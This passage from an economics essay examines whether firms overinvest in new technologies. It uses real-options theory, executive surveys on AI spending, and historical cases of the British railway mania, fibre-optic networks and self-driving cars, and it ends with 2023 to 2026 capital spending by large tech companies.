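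Later surveys found less use of real options. Patricia Ryan and Glenn Ryan reported in 2002 that 11.4 per cent of finance chiefs at large American companies used them, compared with 96 per cent for net present value. In 2007, Stanley Block found that 14 per cent of such companies used them. Baker, Dutta and Saadi's 2011 survey in Canada also found real options to be among the least used methods. Tom Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov, two advocates of real options, had predicted in 2001 that the method would replace net present value within ten years.

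Firms may still behave much as option theory implies they should without calculating option value. Graham and Harvey point out that crude rules such as payback often give similar answers. Suppose a firm requires a $100 million project to return its cost within five years. If the income is steady and lasts forever, the project must earn at least $20 million a year, which is worth $200 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The firm therefore waits until the project is worth twice its cost, the same multiple as in Pindyck's example with 20 per cent volatility.

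But under the same payback rule, firms would reject most growth options, because a pilot that earns nothing never recovers its cost, however valuable the later investment might be. A firm that relies on payback and still runs pilots must be making exceptions, and the surveys don't show how it chooses them.

The drug company Merck was an early and well-known user of formal option valuation. Its finance chief, Judy Lewent, compared the first investment in a research project to an entry fee in an interview with Nichols (1994), *Scientific Management at Merck*. In one case, Merck considered paying a small biotechnology company $2 million over three years for access to its technology, with the right to end the agreement at any time. Merck's analysts valued this right with a formula for share options and found it was worth considerably more than the $2 million.

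The formula needs a figure for the project's volatility, which nobody can observe, so the analysts used the volatility of biotechnology shares. This choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a project would cost $100 million to launch in three years and its expected receipts are worth $80 million today. With an interest rate of 4.5 per cent, the standard formula gives the right to launch it a value of about $24 million if volatility is 50 per cent, but only about $11 million if it is 25 per cent.

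*Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making*, which examines the Merck case, warns that the assumptions in standard option models can conflict with a strategic analysis of the same project. A firm may need to build a new model for each decision, which may partly explain why so few firms use the method. The case for treating Merck's agreement as an option is stronger than the case for its formula, because the payment was small and the company could walk away.

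### Fear of falling behind

IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64 per cent agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand what these are worth to their organisation. The share was 69 per cent in India (IBM, *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*) and 62 per cent in the UK and Ireland (IBM, *2025 CEO study*, 2025).

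This is worded too loosely to count as an admission of recklessness. It refers to "some technologies" rather than AI, and leaves out how much the company spent. An executive who had approved one cheap trial and another who had rebuilt a whole business could both agree. A company also can't be sure what a technology is worth before trying it, so executives who agreed may have been running a sensible pilot rather than panicking. Only 37 per cent of the same executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

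The executives IBM surveyed also said that only 25 per cent of their AI projects had produced the expected return. That would be a poor record for routine investments, but not necessarily for long shots, and IBM doesn't report how large the successes were.

IBM sells AI systems and advice on using them, and its customers have more reason to buy if they believe their competitors are investing. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), the full report on the survey, IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data are choosing not to compete. But the report also recommends small bets that make larger ones possible, which is the growth-option argument. It found that 64 per cent of chief executives believed they would have to take more risk than their competitors to keep their advantage. Competing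 firms can't all take more risk than each other, and if they try, they may end up in a costly contest.

IBM surveyed 2,007 senior executives in the second half of 2025 and found that 79 per cent expected AI to contribute significantly to revenue by 2030, but only 24 per cent had a clear view of where this revenue would come from (IBM, 2026). The executives nevertheless expected investment in AI to grow by about 150 per cent.

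Chief executives have remained optimistic about AI despite disappointing results. In 2024, nearly half of those IBM surveyed expected generative AI mainly to drive growth by 2026. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that only 10 per cent of the 2,000 chief executives surveyed between February and April 2026 said AI was doing so. The comparison isn't exact, because the later question was about agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. Yet 72 per cent now expected AI mainly to drive growth by 2030, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. They may be right if know-how takes years to produce returns, but managers who couldn't admit a mistake would give similar answers.

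Executives gave much more modest answers in a survey by researchers who do not sell AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, reports the answers of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in samples designed to represent firms in general. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

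The 2,007 executives in IBM's survey expected a gain of 42 per cent by 2030. The gap between this and the 1.4 per cent forecast may partly reflect the kinds of company in each survey, and IBM was asking about plans to transform the business. But the two forecasts would justify very different budgets. For a company that produces goods worth $100 million a year, a 1.4 per cent gain is worth roughly $1.4 million a year, which could pay for many software subscriptions but not for rebuilding the company around AI.

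### What Pichai and Zuckerberg have said

Most of these companies buy AI from others. The companies that build the data centres have far more money at stake, and two of their chief executives have discussed the possibility of wasting it.

On a call with investors in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that for Google, the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. He added that the company could find other uses for any surplus equipment. This is the insurance argument, and it closely resembles the newsvendor rule. But Pichai did not estimate the cost of a shortage or of idle capacity, so we can't infer from his statement whether Google should build 10 per cent more than it expects to need or twice as much.

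In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that Meta faced a greater risk if it built too slowly. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five years when it is possible in three. This is also an insurance argument, with an element of preemption, since he assumes that a late company will struggle to recover its position.

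Suppose that $200 billion of early spending has a 10 per cent chance of protecting Meta's position and is otherwise wasted. To break even, Meta would have to gain $1.8 trillion if the spending succeeded, nearly its entire stock market value at the time. With a 30 per cent chance of success, it would have to gain about $470 billion. The plan can therefore be rational despite the possible waste, but only if the probability of success is high or the prize is enormous.

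In November 2025, Pichai told the BBC that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom and that no company, including Google, would be immune if it collapsed. He compared it with the internet, which attracted too much investment but still changed the world. He was talking about collective overinvestment and the lasting benefits of a technology, not making any of the three arguments for a firm's own spending. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because Google may be right to spend heavily in an industry that is spending too much.

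Neither man relied on the option argument. An executive who did would need to say what result would make the company stop. The argument about skill comes up more often among companies that use AI. In *Rewiring the C-suite*, for example, Danske Bank's chief executive, Carsten Egeriis, doubts that a fast follower could catch up, the opposite of Lieberman's view.

Public statements can also be part of the competition. A chief executive who says he would rather waste $200 billion than come second is warning rivals that he won't back down. If they believe him, some may give up, so he has reason to say it even if he privately intends to be more careful.

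### Other motives for the same words

An executive who warns against underinvesting may mainly want to protect their career, enlarge the company or raise its share price. All three motives can lead to private overinvestment, but each should leave evidence that a sound hedge would not.

#### Copying others to protect a reputation

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed why a manager might copy a decision he believes is wrong. Suppose that half of all managers are good judges of new technology. The good judges all see the same evidence, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while the others do no better than chance. One manager invests, and then a second decides whether to follow. Outsiders assume that both are using their own judgement. Once they know the result, they estimate how likely the second manager is to be a good judge.

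| Second manager's decision | If the project succeeds | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invests like the first | 65% | 46% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% |

If the project fails, the second manager's reputation is only 7 points worse for having invested, because the same misleading evidence could have fooled two good judges. If it succeeds, his reputation is 52 points worse for having stayed out.

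If the second manager's own evidence is unfavourable, it cancels out the first manager's favourable decision and leaves an even chance of success. The project costs $60 million and pays $100 million if it succeeds, so it loses $10 million on average. Yet the second manager's rating will average 56 per cent if he invests and 33 per cent if he stays out. If he cares mainly about his career, he will invest and probably say that the company couldn't risk being left behind.

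This depends on good judges tending to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, a manager who was wrong could not excuse himself by pointing out that others were wrong too.

Comparing companies with different amounts to lose could help distinguish copying from a sound hedge. A search company that might lose its advertising to AI should spend more on protection than a company whose customers are unlikely to leave. If both spend a similar share of their revenue, they are more likely to be copying each other. A company spending more after a rival does is weaker evidence of copying, because the rival's spending may have increased the danger. Managers who could easily lose their jobs should also copy more than those whose jobs are secure. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so fear for his job is an unlikely explanation for its spending.

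#### Spending spare cash

A manager who is safe from dismissal may overspend for a different reason. In 1986, Michael Jensen argued that managers of companies with more cash than they can profitably reinvest often prefer to expand the company rather than return the money to shareholders. His main example was the oil industry, where high prices in the 1970s brought in a lot of cash and companies kept exploring even when the expected returns were poor. He cited evidence that oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced larger exploration budgets.

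Jensen saw debt as a remedy, because a company that has to make regular payments has less money to waste. Graham and Harvey found some support for this, since companies of any size with debts above 30 per cent of their assets were more likely than others to use net present value. But these companies may use it only because lenders ask to see the calculations.

Spending that rises with cash doesn't prove Jensen's point, because a company that finds outside funding expensive may have to put off good projects until it can afford them. If the company wanted a project before the money arrived but lacked the cash, the spending may be sound, but Jensen's explanation is more likely if it had rejected the project as unprofitable and only its bank balance has changed. Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer came close to testing this in a 1994 study of 11 companies that had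 received large sums from lawsuits. The money brought no new opportunities, but managers tended to keep it in the company, often for acquisitions that failed, instead of paying it out.

Jensen's argument seems to fit Meta's loss-making virtual-reality division, which is funded by advertising profits, better than it fits the AI build-out. Some companies building AI data centres are now borrowing so much that investors worry about their bonds. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, 38 per cent of fund managers named these bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006 (2026)*. These companies are no longer spending only spare cash, although a manager who wants to run a larger company may also borrow for as long as lenders allow.

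#### Pleasing the stock market

Investors sometimes reward companies merely for being associated with a new technology. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found in 2001 that companies which changed their names to sound like internet businesses gained about 74 per cent relative to the market in the ten days around the announcement. The gain did not depend on how much business they did online. Executives who own shares in their company could profit from a visible AI project in the same way, even if the project lost money.

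Companies that spend to please investors should cut back when investors change their minds, whereas a company with a sound hedge should keep spending for as long as the threat to its business remains. Bank of America's surveys of fund managers suggest that investors have been changing their minds for a year. The bank reports the share who think companies invest too much minus the share who think they invest too little. This net figure was 20 per cent in November 2025, the first time since August 2005 that respondents had expressed this concern, as interactive investor reported. It reached about 35 per cent in a survey earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026), and a record 38 per cent in November 2026, according to Al Bayan's *أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا منذ 20 عاماً* (2026). Only 16 per cent of fund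 managers now want companies to increase their capital expenditure.

The survey question doesn't distinguish private from collective overinvestment. Fund managers have a particular reason to notice collective overinvestment, because a fund that owns shares in several competitors gains nothing when one takes profits from another. The sample is also fairly small, at 169 or 193 investors depending on the news agency (EconoTimes, *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns*, 2026).

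Companies have not simply obeyed these investors. When the figure was 35 per cent, the four largest American technology companies were planning to spend about $650 billion in 2026, and the later estimate was higher. But fund managers can complain without share prices falling. In the earlier survey they were more optimistic overall than at any time since June 2021, so companies could still have expected the market to reward them for spending.

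That reward has since become less certain. Al Bayan reports that an index of chipmakers' shares fell by 27 per cent between early October and mid-November 2026, and that 52 per cent of the fund managers expected a large AI company to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Such a cut would not by itself show that the company had been spending to please investors, because lower share prices also make it more expensive to raise money. The evidence would be stronger if companies with ample cash cut their plans as sharply as those that needed to borrow, while demand and the threat from competitors stayed the same.

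## Case histories: British railways, fibre-optic networks and self-driving cars

Historians can compare what investors in past booms hoped for with what they could have known, while executives in the middle of a boom can only say what they expect. British railways in the 1840s, American fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s and self-driving cars since 2016 all attracted huge sums that many investors never got back. To judge whether these were bad bets, we need to know what information investors had, which argument for early spending applied to them, whether they could stop spending, and who ended up with what they had paid for.

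### British railways

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. In the mid-1830s Parliament authorised 59 more, and railway share prices rose and then collapsed. Yet the lines did well once they opened, and Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes the episode as profitable for investors. People who were told in the 1840s that railways were a mania had therefore heard the same warning in the 1830s, when it turned out to be wrong.

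The second boom was about twice as large. Railway companies needed an Act of Parliament to make landowners sell to them, so we know how much they planned to build. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

| Year | 1843 | 1844 | 1845 | 1846 | 1847 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway authorised | 91 | 805 | 2,700 | 4,538 | 1,354 | 8 |

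Railway construction lagged behind, and spending on it peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Almost all of the money came from private individuals. Odlyzko estimates that total spending over the boom, relative to the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States today.

An index of railway shares fell by 66 per cent between August 1845 and April 1850 (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). Even shareholders in the Great Western, an established company that was paying an 8 per cent dividend in 1845, lost 46 per cent between February of that year and March 1848, after counting dividends. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in another line, which had once reached £120, were down to £20.

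#### Experienced investors and a missing sum

Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this with simple arithmetic. In 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which brought in £6 million a year, or £2,500 a mile. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. Odlyzko infers that investors were counting on revenue of about £60 million, based on the size of that network and the profits they hoped for. They were therefore assuming that a network ten times as large would earn roughly as much per mile, although the first companies had already taken many of the best routes. To reach £60 million, railways would also have had to collect more than a tenth of national income. In 1852 they collected £15 million.

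Hardly anyone had to defend the figure of £60 million, because each company forecast only its own revenue. Companies hired "traffic takers" to count the coaches, carts and canal boats already using a route. This had worked very well in the 1830s, when a new railway's main competitor was a road or canal, but it didn't allow for competition between railways. If a road carried £20,000 worth of traffic a year and two companies planned lines beside it, both could forecast £20,000, and each forecast would be accurate only if the other company gave up. The quality of the work may have declined too. The Manchester and Southampton Railway didn't go to either place, and Edward Watkin, a railway manager, recalled meeting a traffic taker who was working for it in 1844.

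Campbell and Turner studied the lists of railway subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen had subscribed only 1.2 per cent of the capital, and merchants 30.7 per cent. The largest 4 per cent of investors provided half of the total. These figures count against the traditional explanation that widows, clergymen and other amateurs invested irrationally. Insiders don't appear to have swindled other investors either. Members of the committees promoting new railways put up 18.5 per cent of the capital for their own schemes, and they tended to pick lines that did worse than average in the long run.

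These lists show who subscribed at the start, when the profits were largest, but many subscribers could have sold before the crash. Campbell and Turner therefore also looked at who owned Great Western shares in 1843, 1845 and 1848. Far more people had bought before the fall than had sold in time. Merchants were more likely to have gained, while women and inexperienced investors were more likely to have lost. Experienced investors seem to have paid for most of the boom, then passed some of the losses on to others.

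I don't think this contradicts Odlyzko, since someone can know a great deal about business and still fail to add up the forecasts of several hundred companies. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices reflected short-term changes in dividends quite accurately, but not longer-term ones. We would expect this from competent investors who studied each company's next few years but neglected what the industry would look like once everyone had finished building. The shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study made much the same mistake.

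The case for calling this private overinvestment is fairly strong, at least for people who meant to keep their shares, because it rests on figures published at the time rather than on the crash. Its weakness is that Odlyzko had to infer the £60 million. The investors were right about the technology. By 1905 railways were earning £109 million a year, and by the early 1920s Britain had about 24,000 miles of track. Even the remote Scottish valley that a satirist had picked as the most absurd possible route had two railways by 1894. But at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a pound that arrives fifty years late is worth less than 9 pence.

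#### Keeping rivals out

Established railway companies had a better case for building than newcomers did, because they had existing business to protect. Suppose a company could build a £1 million branch that would earn £10,000 a year after running costs and stop a rival from taking £50,000 a year of its existing profit. The branch would return 6 per cent a year to the company, though five sixths of that would be profit it already had. If every company reasons this way, they will build many lines mainly to keep rivals out.

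Companies also fought over territory in Parliament. When the London and York Railway applied for authorisation, the vice-chairman of a rival alleged that its list of subscribers was full of invented people. An inquiry found four invented people among the 1,101 subscribers and concluded that he was only trying to obstruct the scheme, but Campbell and Turner report that the company still failed to get authorisation because of his accusations. Parliament approved the line a year later.

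The historian Mark Casson estimated in 2009 that a well-planned network of about 13,000 miles could have served Britain as well as the 20,000 miles it had just before the First World War. If so, about a third of the track was collective overinvestment. But Casson used knowledge nobody had in the 1840s. Odlyzko (2016) thinks a central planner at the time would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because the experts shared the public's mistaken ideas about what railways were for and how economies grow.

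#### A deposit that was not an option

Railway shares resembled options in that a subscriber first paid only a 10 per cent deposit. The company asked for the rest in instalments, known as calls, as it built the line. Unlike option holders, however, the original subscribers could not walk away, because they were legally liable for the calls once Parliament had approved the company. Someone with £100 could sign up for £1,000 of shares. If the finished line was worth a fifth less than it cost, he would lose £200, twice his deposit. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that small deposits let many schemes raise money at the same time, and that the later calls helped to drive share prices down.

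By the time investors lost faith, finishing a partly built line was often the sensible choice. If a company has spent £700,000 on a line that needs another £300,000 and will be worth £500,000 when it opens, abandoning it loses £700,000 and completing it £500,000. Odlyzko says companies reasoned this way, which is why they spent more in 1850, near the bottom of the market, than in any year before 1845. The time to stop was before construction began, and companies did drop about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised.

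Few of the new companies were still independent by 1850. Most had merged with another company, leased their line to one or closed. The railways' customers probably benefited most. Before railways, coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine, even on good roads. Lawyers and landowners also did well, and they were paid whether or not the railways made a profit. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the boom benefited Britain as a whole. I find that plausible, but the boom should be compared with building the same railways more slowly, not with having none.

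### Fibre-optic networks

Four companies had fibre-optic networks covering the United States in the early 1990s, and 19 did by 2001, according to Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004). He writes that almost all of them were in bankruptcy the next year, which slightly overstates the failures, since AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 avoided it. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. Odlyzko, who studied both this boom and the railways, put the cost of unnecessary telecoms networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere, in a remark to The Economist quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

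#### A false growth rate

The companies were responding to a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. The US Commerce Department published it in 1998, and a former head of the Federal Communications Commission was still repeating it in 2000. The claim had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that traffic only doubled every year after that.

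Doubling every year is still very fast, but over four years it multiplies traffic by 16, whereas doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000. A company that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would have more than a thousand times the capacity it needed.

Many people blamed WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. Its statements from 1998 to 2000 seem to have been mostly about its network's capacity, not the traffic on it. If other companies mistook capacity for traffic, they were using one firm's construction programme as evidence of demand for their own networks.

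Better information was available before companies had built most of the new routes. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman published the lower growth rate in 1998. In his slides *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko noted that nobody had ever produced hard data for the higher rate. He also warned that the glut would take a long time to absorb, and that the difficulty of connecting homes and offices would matter more than the supply of long-distance cable.

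#### How much of the cable was waste?

In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7 per cent of the installed fibre was in use. This famous figure makes the mistake look larger than it was, because most of the cost of a fibre network is in securing the right to cross the land and burying the cable. Extra strands are cheap by comparison, so by the newsvendor rule a company that used all its fibre would have laid too little. Suppose that digging costs $100,000 a mile and each strand adds $100, so that laying 100 strands instead of 10 costs another $9,000. The extra strands are worth having if there is more than a 9 per cent chance that the company would otherwise have to dig again, even though most of them will probably go unused.

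Companies also didn't have to pay for everything at once. Hogendorn notes that the buried cable is a sunk cost, but that companies can wait to buy the lasers and switches that "light" it, and can move or resell them. An unlit, or "dark", strand is therefore an option to expand. But the equipment improved so quickly that few owners needed to use that option. If traffic and the amount of data each strand can carry both double every year, the number of strands in use never has to rise.

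Hogendorn's main contribution is to identify which companies had laid cable themselves. Many of the 19 networks consisted largely of long leases on other companies' cable, or swaps in which companies gave each other access to their routes. When he counted only the miles that companies owned, the industry was no more crowded than one with eight equal competitors. Most of the new construction came from improvements to the AT&T and WorldCom networks and from three large entrants, Qwest, Level 3 and Williams.

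He also tested whether companies expanded to discourage their rivals. He found more evidence of this in total miles than in the miles they owned, and concluded that entry was excessive only in swaps and leases. That is somewhat reassuring, because swaps and leases are easier to undo. EPIK, for example, went from a national network back to its home state of Florida. But route miles don't measure the number of strands in each cable or the price investors paid for the company, so investors could have wasted a great deal of money even if the number of routes was modest.

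#### Overshooting or bad data?

Part of the fibre-optic glut looks like the overshooting that Barbarino and Jovanovic modelled. Nobody in 1997 knew how much people would eventually use the internet, and several companies had to order cable before they could see how well their rivals' cable had sold.

But the companies didn't need to lay more cable to find out how fast traffic was growing, because the network operators could measure it. They had misjudged how fast it was already growing. The swaps made the overshooting worse by hiding weak sales. Overshooting stops when sales disappoint, but companies that swapped capacity could report the other side's payment as revenue. Qwest later had to remove such revenue from its accounts, and WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of ordinary costs. A rival that believed these accounts would have blamed itself for its slow sales.

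I would therefore attribute a moderate glut to overshooting, and the extreme one to false figures. WorldCom's managers had the traffic data, so their decision to keep building looks like private overinvestment. The same decision is harder to call overinvestment for a smaller company that relied on a government report, though that company could have checked the source of the figure before borrowing billions of dollars.

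#### The second owners

Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, owed more than $12 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, then bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. Level 3 bought the Williams network in 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) observes that WorldCom's fibre is now either in use or available to be lit. He adds that servers and office space in the San Francisco area became cheap after the crash, so people could afford to build things because they were useful or fun.

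An owner who buys a network for a few cents on the dollar can make a profit at prices that ruined the builder. That profit is mostly a transfer from the first investors. Society gains only if people use the network more, or sooner, than they would have otherwise. How much customers benefit from the low purchase price depends on competition. Hogendorn points out that when too many American railways served the same route in the nineteenth century, the bankrupt ones shed some debt and kept operating, so the number of competitors stayed the same and prices stayed low. But a fibre company that only leased its cable could disappear.

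The infrastructure left behind by overspending also has to last if it is to be useful later. Railway embankments and buried conduits remain usable for decades with some maintenance, so they could still serve demand that took years to develop.

### Self-driving cars

Carmakers had good reason to fear self-driving cars. If people could summon a cheap driverless taxi, many might stop buying cars, and the company that owned the software might take most of the profit. A carmaker that developed its own system would have a hedge against this, and it could combine the software with its existing factories. Unlike the railway investors, it could also pay in stages.

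Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in commercial service by 2021. In 2017 it promised $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a new company founded by engineers from Google and Uber. Volkswagen agreed in 2019 to contribute $1 billion in cash and a German subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion to Argo, and to buy $500 million of Ford's Argo shares. General Motors (GM) bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and planned to launch a taxi service in 2019.

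As early as 2019, Brent Goldfarb, a business professor, named self-driving cars as a possible bubble in an interview for Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*. He noted that enthusiasts had called the cars inevitable for years, but even the chief executive of Waymo, Google's self-driving company, now doubted that they would ever work in all conditions.

#### How Argo ended

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. Argo had begun running cars without a safety driver in Miami and Austin that May, so its technology had not obviously failed. Ford's stated reasons were that Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. Ford had also decided that it might not need to develop the technology itself. It moved its money to driver-assistance systems, which it could sell sooner, and set up a subsidiary with about 550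 former Argo employees.

Much of the $2.7 billion that Ford wrote off on Argo in 2022 reversed an earlier gain rather than reflecting money spent. Ford had recorded that gain of $3.5 billion, mostly on paper, in 2020, when Volkswagen's investment put a high value on Argo. These swings make the accounts a poor guide to whether the bet was sound.

#### How Cruise ended

GM continued for longer and spent more. One of its partners, the Japanese investor SoftBank, agreed in 2018 to a properly staged deal, with $900 million paid at once and $1.35 billion due when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022, which should have triggered the second payment. Instead, GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and put in the $1.35 billion itself. GM had told investors a few months earlier that Cruise could have revenue of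 $50 billion a year by 2030.

In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the accident. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. GM kept funding the taxi business on a smaller scale until December 2024, by which time it had spent more than $10 billion. It stopped because of the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, it said.

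#### Options that worked, or options held too long?

Ford's exit from Argo looks to me like an option that worked, if somewhat late. The company missed its target date, asked outside investors to help fund the next round, and stopped within about a year when they declined. Their refusal was in effect a judgment of the project by people whose careers didn't depend on it. Ford also kept some of the skill it had paid for.

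GM's record is worse. It missed its own target by years, then bought out a partner when it might have reduced its exposure instead. An accident and a regulator's intervention led it to stop, but only after more than a year of hesitation. The false report also illustrates why Adner and Levinthal distrust stopping rules that depend on what a project's own managers say.

However, Waymo would have failed most stopping rules too. Google began the project in 2009 and did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its parent company, Alphabet, still loses billions of dollars a year on the part of its business that includes Waymo, so Waymo may yet turn out to be a bad investment. Much as with railways, the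 technology's eventual success was compatible with Goldfarb's warning.

Waymo's valuation of $126 billion is a rough guide to what Cruise might have been worth if it had succeeded. GM owned about 90 per cent of Cruise, so its share would have been about $113 billion, and $10 billion of spending would have broken even with a 9 per cent chance of success. This ignores the years of delay, the money still to be spent and the likelihood that Cruise and Waymo would each be worth less if both succeeded. Even so, GM's original bet could have been a reasonable long shot. Its decision in 2022, when Waymo was already ahead, is harder to defend. By December 2024, the $10 billion already spent was irrelevant to whether GM should put in billions more to catch a leader with a richer parent, and I think GM was right not to.

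Alphabet's success does not show that GM and Ford should have persisted. Alphabet could wait for a return because its advertising business produced far more cash than it needed, whereas Ford and GM also had to pay for electric cars. If all three companies had kept going, at least one might well have lost much more than it did.

The losses on self-driving cars fell mainly on the shareholders of large, diversified companies, and no bank or pension fund collapsed as a result. But the failed projects also left less for other firms to use. Another firm can run trains on a bankrupt railway, while half-finished driving software is worth little without the people who wrote it. Mostly their experience survived, and they took it to new employers. Waymo also gained from having fewer competitors.

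### The booms that nobody remembers

Lists of famous cases like these tend to support the same conclusion, that booms end in a crash. The BIS, for example, compares the AI boom with the canal boom of the 1830s, the railways, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its returns could justify, and a recession followed. But a list that includes only booms that ended badly cannot show how often booms end that way.

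In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid choosing only technologies that had bubbles. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, which they took from earlier research on long-term economic growth regardless of whether investors had speculated in them. After working out what distinguished the innovations with bubbles, they tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies.

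Many important inventions never produced a boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch found a large one in radio, smaller ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, despite its enormous effect on people's lives. A bubble was more likely when nobody knew which business would make money from the technology, investors could buy shares in companies devoted mainly to it, a persuasive story was circulating, and many inexperienced people were investing.

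Their best illustration compares the same technology in two cities. After Charles Brush demonstrated electric street lighting in Cleveland in 1879, a small group of wealthy local businessmen financed his company and its offshoots. They couldn't easily trade the shares and mostly held on to them. In London, where small investors could buy shares and settle up two weeks later, the same lighting system set off a bubble in 1882. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of that year. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the crash, along with lobbying by gas companies, for a law that delayed electric lighting in London into the 1890s and denied British firms practice with the technology. A bust can therefore hold back a country's use of a useful technology as well as leave behind cheap equipment.

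This is a much better test than a handful of famous crashes, but it is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" if many novices were investing and there was a story to draw them in, which are also two of the four conditions they say cause bubbles. The railways are also a difficult case for them. Goldfarb told Maryland Today that the railway boom fitted all four conditions reasonably well, but Campbell and Turner found that novices supplied very little of the capital.

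The study is also about share prices, which can rise and fall even when a firm hasn't spent too much. Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish investors who were fooled from those who made a reasonable bet that turned out poorly, but they admit that this is hard even for early telephone shares. In 1879 the Bell company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months, after it had settled a dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, buyers were paying $600. They may have been speculating, or they may have understood that Bell's most dangerous competitor had just left the market. A study of share prices would also largely miss the billions that the parent companies of Argo and Cruise spent on self-driving cars, because investors couldn't buy shares in either subsidiary on a stock exchange.

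Nearly all of the 58 innovations eventually mattered. The sample includes technologies that succeeded without a bubble, but few that failed quietly after a company had spent heavily on them. It can help show when investors become too optimistic, but not how often a firm that invests early in an unproven technology recovers its money.

Missed investments are even harder to find. Odlyzko recalls that in the early 1980s McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 800,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million. A company that believed the forecast had no reason to build a network and would have recorded no write-down. In 1994 AT&T paid about $11.5 billion for McCaw Cellular, which had built one.

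## The AI build-out of 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows yet how the AI build-out will end, so we have to judge it on the kind of evidence companies have when they commit the money, such as their sales, their contracts and their best guess at how long a chip will stay useful.

### The record to October 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about five times as much on buildings and equipment in 2026 as they did in 2023. The table's figures up to 2025 come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2026 figures are the companies' own October forecasts, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

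| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 141 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 |

The table probably exaggerates Microsoft's growth, because the company's first three figures are for years ending in June and companies count leased equipment in different ways. Amazon's figures include warehouses. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of its $79 billion in spending in the third quarter of 2026.

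In January the four companies expected to spend about $640 billion this year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to reach a trillion dollars.

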